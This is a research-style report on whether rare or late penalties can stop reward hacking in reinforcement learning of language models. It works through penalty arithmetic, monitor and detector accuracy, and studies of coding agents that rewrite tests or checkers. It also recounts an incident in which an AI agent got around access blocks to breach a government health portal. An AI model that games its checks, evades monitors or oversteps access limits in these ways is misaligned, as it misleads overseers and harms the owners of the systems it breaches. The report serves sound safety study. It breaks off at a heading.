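# Whether sparse or delayed penalties can suppress undesired behaviour in reinforcement learning

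## How a reinforcement learner meets a penalty, and why penalties come late or seldom

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that higher-scoring acts become more frequent. Engineers have used it for board games and robots, and they now use it for the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The scoring rule rarely captures everything its designers want, so some acts earn a high score in a way nobody intended. Designers can penalise such an act by subtracting from the score, but only once they discover it. They never discover many of these acts, and they discover others only weeks later.

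An unwanted act of this kind is a shortcut that earns more immediate reward than the behaviour the designers intended. When the shortcut exploits a flaw in the reward, researchers call it reward hacking. A standard example is a coding agent that rewrites the tests so that they pass, instead of fixing the program.

### From reward to behaviour

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines the basic terms for readers outside the field. The state *s* is the information available at the moment of choice. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each act *a* in that state, and the reward, r(s, a), is the immediate payoff. In a language model, the state is the text so far, an act is the next piece of text, and the policy is the network itself. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

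Most tasks take many steps, so the learner needs a total as well as a payoff per step. That total is the return, the sum of rewards from some point in the rollout onward:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. Economists interpret it as a person's impatience. In reinforcement learning, Rawat notes, it is often a tuning parameter that the user picks, and one of its uses is to keep an infinite sum of rewards finite. An engineer who picks γ for mathematical convenience also decides, perhaps unintentionally, how much a late penalty counts.

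The value V(s) is the average return the learner can expect from state *s* before it chooses an act. Q(s, a) is the average return it can expect once it has chosen act *a*. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the act is than the learner's average from that state.

Rawat illustrates the difference between reward and advantage with a manager who runs a bus whose engine has either low or high mileage, and who each period keeps the engine or replaces it. Keeping a high-mileage engine gives a reward of 0.2 and leaves it as it is. Replacing it gives a reward of −0.5 and brings back a low-mileage engine, which gives a reward of 1 per period until it wears out. With γ at 0.9, the expected return is 4.31 for replacing the worn engine and 4.08 for keeping it. Keeping the engine gives 0.7 more reward immediately but 0.23 less expected return,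 so its advantage is negative even though its reward is positive. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. The distinction matters when setting a penalty, which has to make the shortcut's expected return lower than what the learner would otherwise have got, but does not have to make its reward negative.

Policy-gradient methods, the family that dominates language-model training, act on the advantage directly. The policy depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, θ. After sampling some acts, the algorithm changes θ by

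Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is a small step size and the last term is the direction in which θ must move to make the sampled act more likely. A positive advantage moves θ that way and a negative one moves it the opposite way. The size of the advantage sets the size of the move. Since language models choose their words through a formula (the softmax) that gives every option some probability, no finite number of such moves takes an act to exactly zero. Suppression is always a matter of degree.

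### A coding agent with a shortcut

The rest of this report uses one example. A coding agent works on tasks that an automatic test scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The agent can take a shortcut that always passes the test. Honest attempts pass three times in eight, so they average 0.375, and the gain from the shortcut, *g*, is 0.625. If the shortcut is detected, the agent loses the penalty, *P*, and scores 1 − *P*.

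Suppose the agent takes the shortcut with probability *p*, and a single parameter in θ governs that choice. Without a penalty, the policy gradient pushes that parameter upward with strength p(1 − p)g. The push is about 0.006 at p = 1% and about 0.156, some 25 times stronger, at p = 50%. A shortcut can therefore stay rare early in training and then spread quickly, and a designer who checks only at the start will see little sign of it. The factor p(1 − p) also multiplies an average penalty, so while the shortcut is rare, the corrective push is weak and there are few instances to catch.

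Real training uses samples instead of averages. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, the model makes a group of rollouts on the same prompt, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which has an odd effect on penalties that is discussed later. Suppose that in a group of sixteen, eight rollouts use the shortcut and the eight honest ones succeed at their usual rate. Eleven of the sixteen then earn 1, so the mean is 0.6875.

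| Rollout | Number in the group | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8 | 1 | +0.3125 |
| Honest, passes | 3 | 1 | +0.3125 |
| Honest, fails | 5 | 0 | −0.6875 |

The algorithm makes each honest success and each shortcut more likely by the same amount, because both earn the same reward. It also makes honest failures less likely, so over the group the shortcuts receive a total push of +2.5 and the honest attempts −2.5.

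Now suppose a reviewer catches one of the eight shortcuts, with P = 1. That rollout earns 0, the mean drops to 0.625, and the caught rollout's advantage becomes −0.625. The other seven shortcuts still have a positive advantage, so the total push toward the shortcut only falls from 2.5 to 2.0. The penalty makes the caught rollout less likely, but the update still leaves the agent more inclined to cheat than it was before.

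### What the penalty is to the learner

This arithmetic works whether or not the agent understands that someone disapproves. Rawat traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1898 shut cats in latched boxes with food outside. The first cat to escape the simplest box clawed and pushed for 160 seconds before it hit the latch by accident. By its 24th trial it took 6 seconds, having improved steadily with no moment of insight. Thorndike concluded that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely and those followed by discomfort become less likely. A policy gradient is a mechanical version of that rule. A sufficiently capable language model may well form some notion of why its score dropped, and that possibility matters later, in judging whether it has learned to avoid the act or only to avoid detection.

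Discomfort alone does not guarantee that the right behaviour fades, though. In a 1969 experiment by Leon Kamin, which Rawat also recounts, rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. Kamin then paired the noise with a light and gave the same shock. When he later showed the light alone, the rats did not fear it. They already expected the shock from the noise, so it did not surprise them and they did not learn to associate it with the light. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this as a formula in which the change in a prediction is proportional to the outcome minus the prediction. The advantage is similarly the gap between what happened and what the learner expected, and the algorithm applies that gap to whatever it is updating at the time.

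The other condition for a penalty to change behaviour, and the easier one to overlook, is that training must use it. If a reviewer writes a damning note on a rollout or a monitor logs an alert, θ stays the same unless the note or alert alters a reward or otherwise enters an update. Likewise, nothing the agent does during an evaluation changes θ, because engineers are measuring the model without adjusting it.

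### Too small, too seldom, too late

A penalty can be weak in at least three ways, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

A penalty can be too small to work even when the detector catches every shortcut. If each shortcut is penalised by 0.25, it still earns 0.75, which is twice what an honest attempt earns on average. This is the simplest fault to fix, because the designer can raise P.

The penalty can also come too seldom. Say P is 1, so that a caught shortcut earns nothing, but the detector catches only one shortcut in eight (the detection rate, *q*). The shortcut then earns 0.875 on average, still 0.5 more than honest work. Raising P can correct the average (the next section covers how far), but it doesn't make penalties more frequent. Among groups of sixteen like the one above, with eight shortcuts each caught independently, about 34% contain no penalty when q = 1/8, and about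 92% when q = 1%. In those groups the algorithm reinforces the shortcut exactly as if the penalty did not exist, however large P is.

A penalty can also arrive too late. If it arrives within the rollout, each step of delay shrinks it by a factor of γ, and the algorithm must work out which of many earlier actions caused it, a problem known as credit assignment. If it arrives after the rollout ends, it may have no effect at all, because many policy-gradient systems use a rollout for one or a few updates and then discard it. After that, there is no longer a reward to subtract the penalty from, and increasing P does not help because the penalty never enters an update.

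These combine, of course. A designer who relies on spot checks by human reviewers will usually get penalties that are both rare and late.

### Why designers end up with such penalties

When a penalty misses most of its targets, the main reason is the cost of checking for them. Rawat observes that reinforcement-learning researchers can generate millions of rollouts at negligible marginal cost because they own the simulator. Judging those rollouts doesn't get cheaper with scale if a person has to read each one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" from its agents' past activity, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). At one minute each, reading a single billion runs would take one person about 1,900 years without sleep. Automatic detectors therefore have to do nearly all of the judging, with people looking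 at a small sample.

Some harm also becomes apparent only later. A test suite can score a program within seconds, but a security hole in it may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Detectors also miss cases, partly because they are built to catch the misbehaviour their designers anticipated. Making them stricter catches more shortcuts but also flags more acceptable acts, which raises the false-alarm rate, *f*.

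The Medicare case of 2026 illustrates all of these points. In June, OpenAI was running an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), drawing on the company's statement, reports that one of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the figure and, according to Information Age, first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health body. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and got the server to run commands without a login. It read internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached any patient records.

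The intrusion took place on 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Australia), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI learned of it in August, and its security team had documented it in a review by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The company began that review after its agents attacked the software firm Hugging Face in July. It told the Australian government about the intrusion on 10 September, by email to a public address.

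*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that there were blocks telling the agent "no" and that the agent found a way around them. Such a block adds a few steps to the agent's task, but it is not a penalty in training. Unless the reward function deducts for those steps or for the attempt itself, an agent that gets past the block and returns with the right number scores as well as one that found the number in a published table. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to notice, so detection failed on both sides.

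The public accounts leave open whether the agent was rewarded for the intrusion. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the activity "during internal training and evaluation", while The Straits Times reports the company as saying it happened during evaluation. If it happened in an evaluation, no update would have followed, so the episode would have neither reinforced nor discouraged the behaviour. If it happened in training and the reward checked only the answer, the algorithm would have reinforced the intrusion along with everything else in the rollout, and seven or eight weeks of further updates would have followed before anyone knew there was anything to penalise.

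Even after the offence was discovered, its severity was hard to judge. In an email of 10 September quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to IT-Online. In a related incident at the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to pull aggregate survey statistics, and OpenAI says it is unclear how far that information was meant to be accessible. Even with the full record, a designer could not confidently label that rollout a shortcut or an acceptable act.

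Discovery can be much faster than this. OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring of models in training, and The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the new measures let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. IT-Online relays the company's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the June activity and paged staff for urgent review, though OpenAI made that assessment with hindsight about a known case. Two days is a great improvement on twelve weeks for the public agencies concerned, but an alarm can still lower the rollout's reward if it sounds before the learner's update, and an hour after the update may already be too late.

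## How large the penalty must be when only some acts are caught

If a detector flags only some shortcuts before the update, a designer can try to compensate by penalising those more heavily, much as a railway with few ticket inspectors charges a stiff fine. The penalty needed on average is simple to calculate, but it may be too small on the hardest tasks. When catches are rare, the learner may also need to take thousands of shortcuts before the average penalty it has received is close to the expected one.

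### The break-even penalty

With a detection rate of *q* and a penalty of *P*, the coding agent's shortcuts earn 1 − qP on average, against 0.375 for honest attempts. The shortcut stops paying once the average penalty exceeds the gain of 0.625:

qP > g, or equivalently P > g / q

The break-even penalty is g/q. It is 0.625 if the detector catches every shortcut, 6.25 if it catches one in ten, and 62.5 if it catches one in a hundred. The last figure is over sixty times the reward for passing a test.

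A penalty below break-even slows the spread of the shortcut but does not stop it. It reduces the policy gradient's push toward the shortcut from p(1 − p)g to p(1 − p)(g − qP). With q = 0.1 and P = 3, the last factor falls from 0.625 to 0.325, so the shortcut spreads at roughly half the speed. A designer who stops training early could mistake this slow spread for suppression.

### When the detector catches everything

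The cleanest test of the formula is a setting where q is 1 and only the size of the penalty varies. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built such a setting from the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives and returns two Python files, one for its answer and one that checks the answer, so it can rewrite the checker to accept anything or change the target to a number it can reach. Training rewards the model when the returned check passes, and adds a small reward for correct formatting. The researchers separately compute whether the answer solves the original puzzle, so they know exactly which rollouts are hacks.

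The penalty experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. It was first trained on some 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained a cheat. That small share was enough for reinforcement learning with GRPO, without a penalty, to take the model from almost no hacking to a final rate above 96%.

In the penalised runs, a genuine solution earned a reward of 1, a failed attempt earned 0, and a hack earned 1 − P, where P was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties were more effective. The model's genuine puzzle-solving kept improving.

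In the formula, the gain from a hack is 1 minus the honest solve rate. A good guide to that rate is a control run in which Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the starting data. That model hardly hacked, and it ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles. At that rate the gain is 0.22, which is well below the penalties of 0.5 and 0.75 but only just below 0.25. A penalty of 0.25 is large enough only once the model solves 75% of puzzles honestly, while the threshold is 50% for a penalty of 0.5 and 25% for 0.75. A model that is still learning will spend some time below 75%, which fits the finding that larger penalties worked better.

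The hacking that remained may have been on puzzles the model could not solve. On such a puzzle, an honest failure earns 0, while a hack still earns 0.25 under the harshest penalty tried. The hack gains 1 before the penalty, so it remains the better option under any penalty below 1. If the model hacked every puzzle it could not solve and no others, the hacking rate would settle near 22%, close to the 20% ceiling the researchers report. This is only suggestive, but in one published transcript the model does try several combinations and fail to reach the target before it rewrites the checker.

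GRPO compares rollouts on the same prompt, so the break-even penalty depends on the gain on each task rather than the average gain across tasks. For the coding agent, the average gain of 0.625 gives a break-even penalty of 6.25 at q = 0.1. On a task that the agent never passes honestly, the gain is 1, so the break-even penalty is 10 at q = 0.1 and 100 at q = 0.01. A designer who wants the penalty to work on the hardest tasks should use the full reward for a pass in the formula instead of the average gain.

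The penalties also had some effect outside the puzzle, which suggests the models had learned something slightly broader than to leave one particular file alone. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary programming problems and used another language model to identify solutions that hard-coded the visible test answers. As the penalty in training rose, the share of such solutions among those that passed the visible tests fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on the HumanEval benchmark, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on problems from the programming site LeetCode.

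### What false alarms cost

A real detector also accuses some innocent attempts. If it flags a share *f* of honest work, honest work averages 0.375 − fP, and the condition becomes

(q − f)P > g, or P > g / (q − f)

Only the difference between the two rates counts. The part of the penalty that falls equally on both kinds of behaviour cancels out.

| Detection rate (q) | False-alarm rate (f) | Break-even penalty | Average for honest work at that penalty |
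|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 6.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 8.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 12.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 62.5 | −5.25 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 62.5 | 0.375 |

If q equals f, the penalty falls as often on honest work as on the shortcut, so increasing its size doesn't help. If q is lower than f, raising P makes the shortcut relatively more attractive. A crude detection rule could easily have this effect. For example, a rule that flags any edit to a test file would catch conscientious programmers who add tests and miss an agent that tampers with a helper file.

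Negative average returns can make giving up the agent's best option. In the fourth row, honest attempts and shortcuts both earn −0.25, but the agent can usually submit something worthless that the detector ignores and earn 0. Without this third option, the negative averages would be harmless, because the learner responds to differences in return. For honest attempts to earn more than giving up, fP must stay below 0.375. Combined with the break-even condition, this means f must be less than 0.375 times q, so the detector has to flag shortcuts at least 2.7 times as often as honest attempts. For any task where a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the ratio f/q must be lower than the honest pass rate. If the agent passes one time in five, the detector must be more than five times as likely to flag a shortcut as an honest attempt.

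### Detectors that err at random

The fullest evidence on imperfect detectors comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, in three settings where reward hacking appears without prompting or prior training to encourage it. They used GRPO with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt at each step, turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and ran each condition with ten random seeds.

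Most of the results come from the coding setting, where the model works on 992 LeetCode problems and initially solves about 20% of them. It receives a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the answer, run_tests(). If the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), the environment runs that function instead of the real tests. With no intervention, every run ended in reward hacking, which the researchers define as hacks outnumbering correct answers.

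In the medical setting, the model answers patients' questions, each followed by a leading suggestion that is right half the time. The model earns 1.0 for agreeing with a reference physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. A hack therefore earns less than a correct answer, but hacking can still increase the model's reward, because always agreeing with the patient would average 0.75 and the model started at about 25% correct on its training questions. In the third setting, the model writes one-paragraph biographies, and the reward counts detail double, so made-up facts increase the reward.

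To separate a detector's accuracy from its other weaknesses, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The 90%-accurate detector therefore has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Each flag carried a penalty of 3.0, equal to the reward for a correct solution.

In their calculation for the 90% detector, a caught hack keeps only the 0.5 for compiling and an uncaught one earns 3.5, so hacks average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. By the time hacking typically breaks out, the model solves about 35% of problems. An honest attempt then averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0, minus 0.3 for false alarms, which comes to 1.25, more than a hack earns. The same calculation is less favourable to honest attempts for the other detectors and for the starting solve rate of 20%.

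| Detector accuracy | Average for a hack | Average for an honest attempt, 35% solved | Average for an honest attempt, 20% solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | −0.40 |

With the 90% detector, hacking and trying earn the same reward at first, and trying earns more as the model improves. With the 70% detector, hacking earns about twice as much as trying, and the penalty would have to be nearly 4.9 instead of 3.0 to reverse that at a solve rate of 35%. With the coin toss, no penalty would be large enough to reverse it.

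The results are consistent with this. Hacking fell as the simulated detectors became more accurate, and coding performance after training roughly followed the expected values. The 70% detector suppressed hacking at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. However, the real detectors were easy to match, since most runs with them still ended in hacking because the model learned what they missed, which a later section covers.

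An earlier pilot in *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) fits the formula less well. It used the same loophole and penalty, with three 200-step runs per condition. Hacking rose above 20% in only one penalised run, which used the 90% detector. Hacking stayed below 20% in the runs with the 70% detector, although the formula predicts that it should have earned a large net reward there.

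With only three runs, this could be luck. The runs may also have been too short. At a solve rate of 20%, the 70% detector cuts the gain from 2.4 to 1.2, so hacking should spread at about half its usual speed. Unpenalised runs took 80 to 100 steps to discover the loophole and hack, so at half speed a run might well finish its 200 steps before hacking had spread far. The 2026 experiments used 400 steps in the coding setting to test the detectors harder.

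The average reward for honest work was supposed to protect the one pilot run that failed. At around step 50, the detector missed a few hacks, and their high scores lifted the average reward for hacking above the average for everything else. The update therefore made hacking more likely. By about step 100, hacks made up roughly 20% of rollouts and their average reward had settled at the expected 0.8. A competent honest attempt earns more than that, but a failed one earns only 0.5, so hacking still earned more on problems the model could not solve.

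*Steering RL Training* suggests a penalty of 4.0, which would bring the average hack down to −0.10. The formula gives nearly the same answer if the gain is taken from the hardest problems. With a gain of 3.0 and a difference of 0.8 between q and f, the break-even penalty is 3.75. The researchers expected that a penalty of 4.0 would probably have prevented the failure, but they did not report trying it. They also warned that a heavier penalty would do more damage whenever it was applied to innocent code. The pilot gives some support to this concern, since coding performance in its penalised runs tended to be worse when the detector was less accurate (a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and performance).

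### Light and infrequent penalties

With a real detector, the designer can apply more pressure by raising the penalty or by lowering the threshold of suspicion at which the detector flags an act. A lower threshold catches more hacks but also flags more innocent work. Wong and colleagues tried both methods in the coding setting. They set the penalty at 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct solution (1.5, 3.0 and 6.0), and they varied the thresholds of two detectors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a larger language model acting as judge.

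Light penalties failed to prevent hacking, and so did detectors that caught few hacks. In those runs, the model was penalised for some hacks but learned to hack anyway, without learning to evade the detector first or at the same time. This is what should happen when the penalty is below break-even, so a designer who sees hacking spread despite a penalty should check whether the penalty is too small for the detection rate before suspecting that the model has learned to evade the detector.

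The researchers published the probe's detection rates on held-out coding answers at three thresholds. The last two columns of the table below apply the break-even formula to those rates, assuming that the model solves 35% of problems, which makes the gain 1.95.

| Probe threshold | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged | Break-even penalty | As a multiple of the reward for a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
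| Strict | 13% | 0.8% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Standard | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Loose | 88% | 39.7% | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The ordinary penalty of 3.0 is too small at every threshold. Doubling it to 6.0 is enough for the standard and loose thresholds, but the strict one would need a penalty of more than five times the reward for a correct answer. Moving from standard to loose catches far more hacks but barely lowers the break-even penalty, because false alarms rise almost as much.

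Looser thresholds helped more than the break-even formula would suggest. Wong and colleagues found that raising either the penalty or the share of hacks caught made suppression more effective, and in one run with the loose threshold the model never took up hacking. The formula predicts which behaviour earns more reward on average, but a training run of fixed length may end before that behaviour takes over. At the starting solve rate, a penalty of 3.0 with the loose threshold removes about 60% of the gain from hacking, which would slow its spread considerably.

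The researchers measure the pressure from a detector as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Configurations with a higher value tended to have a smaller share of runs that hacked or collapsed (r = −0.65). The correlation is fairly strong, but it does not isolate the effect of punishing hacks. The model rarely hacks in the first 20 steps, so nearly all the penalties in that window are false alarms. The measure therefore reflects how heavily the detector penalises all outputs, and configurations that score high on it also tend to catch more hacks later.

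A penalty can also be too large. One version rose in proportion to the detector's suspicion score, so almost every answer lost some reward. When this penalty was given double weight, its average came close to the reward for a correct solution, and 40% of the runs collapsed. The model stopped attempting the problems and submitted answers such as a function that returned its own input. One such answer earned 0.45, nearly the full 0.5 for code that compiles, because the detector gave it a low suspicion score. This is the third option from the section on false alarms, in which honest work is penalised so heavily that giving up earns more reward. Only 12 of the 670 training runs collapsed, and two of those had a different cause.

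The biography setting shows how much detection can matter. A judge with the original threshold did nothing to reduce hacking. With a lower threshold, a more capable judge and easier subjects, hacking fell by 86 percentage points compared with unmonitored runs. Removing the changes one at a time showed that the lower threshold and the better judge were both critical. The probe in the same setting did poorly because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, compared with 68% on the test data beforehand. If false alarms stay the same, that drop more than doubles the break-even penalty. The q in the formula therefore has to be the detection rate for the shortcuts the model is currently taking.

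### Equal averages are not equally easy to learn from

A heavier penalty can offset a lower detection rate on average. Catching half the shortcuts with a penalty of 2.5 each, or one in a hundred with a penalty of 125, takes an average of 1.25 from each shortcut, twice the gain. But the learner receives only the penalties that occur, and when penalties are rare and large, a small sample of shortcuts gives a poor estimate of the average penalty.

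One way to measure the difference is to ask how many shortcuts it takes before the penalty clearly outweighs the gain. After *n* shortcuts, the average penalty per shortcut varies around qP with a standard error of P√(q(1 − q)/n). Suppose the designer wants the average penalty, less two standard errors, to exceed the gain. With qP held at twice the gain, the gain cancels out and the answer depends only on the detection rate:

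n = 16(1 − q) / q

| Detection rate | Penalty size | Shortcuts needed | Catches among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 144 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 125 | 1,584 | 16 |

A policy gradient updates after every batch, whatever the batch contains, without first testing for statistical significance. The calculation only indicates how much experience it takes for luck to average out. The last column is probably the most useful part. When detection is rare, the learner needs roughly 16 catches, and the designer has to ask how many shortcuts it will take before then.

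Meanwhile, the shortcut earns its immediate reward every time. At a detection rate of 1%, there is a 13% chance that the first 200 shortcuts all go unpunished, and the shortcut keeps spreading during such a streak. In a run with 256 rollouts per step, like those of Wong and colleagues, a shortcut that appears in 1% of rollouts would produce 1,584 instances in about 620 steps, which is longer than any of their main runs. If the shortcut has already spread to 20% of rollouts, this takes only 31 steps, but by then the penalty has to reverse established behaviour.

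Raising the penalty further has limited benefit, because it widens the margin over the gain but also makes the average noisier. However large P becomes, the number of shortcuts needed at a 1% detection rate never falls below 396. Raising the detection rate from 1% to 10% helps much more, cutting the number from 1,584 to 144.

Very large penalties also leave little room for error. A single catch at P = 125 costs 200 times the gain, and it counts against everything the agent did in that rollout, including any good code. A false-alarm rate of just 0.3% would cost honest work 0.375 on average, which is all it earns. (Training algorithms often rescale or cap such extremes, which creates difficulties of its own.)

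It is usually better to catch more shortcuts and penalise each one less. With a fixed budget for checking, a designer might catch more by assigning human reviewers to the kinds of task where the shortcut is most likely, instead of spreading them evenly.

### Reducing the gain

The formula has another term, and lowering *g* works as well as raising P. If honest work pays better, a smaller penalty is enough.

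Animal experiments show a similar pattern. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014) trained rats to press one lever to seek cocaine or sugar water and another to take it. Over eight daily sessions, half of the cycles, chosen at random, ended in a brief foot shock instead of the reward. Even at that rate, the shocks reduced responding in every group, but much less in the rats working for cocaine, the stronger reward, than in those working for sugar.

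Some of the cocaine-trained rats could also get sugar water from a dispenser. Without this alternative, a shock for taking cocaine suppressed responding less than a shock for seeking it. When sugar water was available, that difference disappeared. The alternative also helped punishment suppress cocaine seeking in rats with a long history of cocaine use, though a significant proportion of them kept seeking it despite the punishment. The experiment did not vary the strength or frequency of the shock, so it cannot show whether frequent mild punishment works better than rare severe punishment. A rat's habits are also only a loose analogy for a policy gradient.

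The simplest way to make honest work more rewarding for a language model is to give it tasks that it can do. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their LeetCode problems with easier ones, which raised the starting solve rate from 20% to 49% and so lowered the gain from 2.4 to about 1.5. With no penalty, the share of runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and where hacking occurred, it began about 70 steps later on average. The easier problems also reduced hacking in runs with a detector. The researchers extended the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps to check whether hacking had only been postponed, and the rates hardly changed.

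## What delay does to a penalty

The break-even penalty, g/q, is calculated for a penalty that arrives at the same time as the reward for the shortcut. The effect of a delay depends on the algorithm, and in some common ways of training language models a late penalty counts as much as an immediate one.

### Discounting

If the penalty arrives *d* steps after the reward, the learner multiplies it by a further γ^d, so the shortcut stops paying when

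qγ^d P > g, or equivalently P > g / (qγ^d)

For the coding agent with a detection rate of 0.1, this gives the following break-even penalties.

| Delay in steps | Weight left at γ = 0.99 | Break-even penalty at γ = 0.99 | Break-even penalty at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 90% | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 37% | 17 | 6.9 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 950 | 10.3 |

At γ = 0.99, a penalty loses half its weight for every 69 steps of delay. A designer could set P to 950 to compensate, but the penalty would then fall at nearly full weight on the actions just before it, which had nothing to do with the shortcut.

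The delay in this formula is the gap between the reward and the penalty. If the agent tampers with a test at step 50 and receives both its score and its penalty at step 550, discounting shrinks both equally and the break-even penalty stays at 6.25. The penalty deters less when it comes after the reward.

The effect of a delay also depends on what the designer counts as a step. Suppose the penalty comes ten tool calls after the reward, and each call takes 200 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time). If each call is a step, 90% of the penalty remains at γ = 0.99. If each token is a step, the delay is 2,000 steps and about two billionths of the penalty remains. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, point out the same sensitivity in robot control, where the same delay in seconds spans more steps if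 the controller acts more often.

Setting γ to 1 stops discounting from shrinking a delayed penalty, and the total reward stays finite in tasks that always end. The learner still has to work out which action caused the penalty.

### Passing the penalty back one step at a time

One family of algorithms, temporal-difference (TD) learning, keeps a running estimate of Q(s, a), the expected return from each act. After every step it moves the estimate toward the reward it has just received plus its own estimate for the next step:

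new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A penalty at the end of a rollout changes only the last estimate. The next rollout through the same state can carry the penalty's effect back one step, and later rollouts can carry it further until it reaches the shortcut.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) calculates how slow this is when all estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end. The estimate *i* steps before the last one gets its first update no earlier than episode *i*, and that update is α^(i+1) times the reward. With α = 0.1 and a shortcut ten steps back, the first update to the shortcut's estimate is one hundred-billionth of the penalty.

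Until the penalty gets there, the estimate for the shortcut is too high. In statistical terms it has a bias, which for a single TD update equals

γ (E[estimated Q(s′, a′)] − E[true Q(s′, a′)])

Even with a correct and fixed target, *n* temporal-difference (TD) updates with learning rate α leave a fraction (1 − α)^n of the original error. When the reward is delayed, the target is also wrong until the next state's estimate has been corrected. Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates TD needs to remove the bias grows exponentially with the delay.

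Many algorithms use eligibility traces to carry a penalty back to earlier acts faster. Each act gets a trace of 1 when the agent takes it. The trace then shrinks by a factor of γλ per step, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1, so after *k* steps it is (γλ)^k. When an outcome is better or worse than predicted, the algorithm updates every earlier act in proportion to its remaining trace. With the common values γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the trace falls to 0.2% after 100 steps, whereas discounting alone would leave 37%. The rest of the penalty still has to pass back through the value estimates step by step.

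One of *RUDDER*'s test tasks closely resembles a shortcut with a late penalty. An agent moves around a grid. If it starts by going up and then right, it immediately loses 50 points but gains 150 at the end. Any other first two moves earn 50 points immediately and nothing later. The wrong choice therefore looks 100 points better until the learner connects the final reward with the first moves. Q-learning (a TD method) with eligibility traces needed about 14,700 episodes when episodes lasted 6 steps and about 44,000 when they lasted 10.

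In another of the tasks, training time grew less sharply over longer delays. Q-learning with traces took about 66,000 episodes at a delay of 10 steps, 172,000 at 20 and 467,000 at 40. Each doubling of the delay multiplied the number of episodes by roughly 2.7, which is steep but well short of exponential. The theorem describes the size of the first update, and later updates add to that, so it is safer to treat the theorem as a guide to how weak the early signal is than as a forecast of training time.

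### When nothing records the act

One-step TD fails completely if the later states contain no record of the shortcut. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that the final reward can depend on a state alone only if that state stores what earlier actions contributed.

Suppose the software around the coding agent deletes old text to save space, so that by step 80 the agent's state is the same whether or not it tampered with a test. A penalty arrives at step 120 and averages 1.25 per act of tampering, twice the gain from tampering. If half the rollouts that reach step 80 involved tampering, the estimated value of that shared state falls by 0.625. This lowers the estimate equally for rollouts with and without tampering, so tampering keeps its full advantage of 0.625 however large P is.

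A language model's state is the text so far, which normally includes the act. The state can omit the act if the surrounding software shortens or summarises the text, or if the tampering happened in a separate process whose record isn't in the text. Eligibility traces and full returns can still carry the penalty back to the act, because they follow the sequence of acts and don't depend on the states recording it.

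### Full returns and the noise they carry

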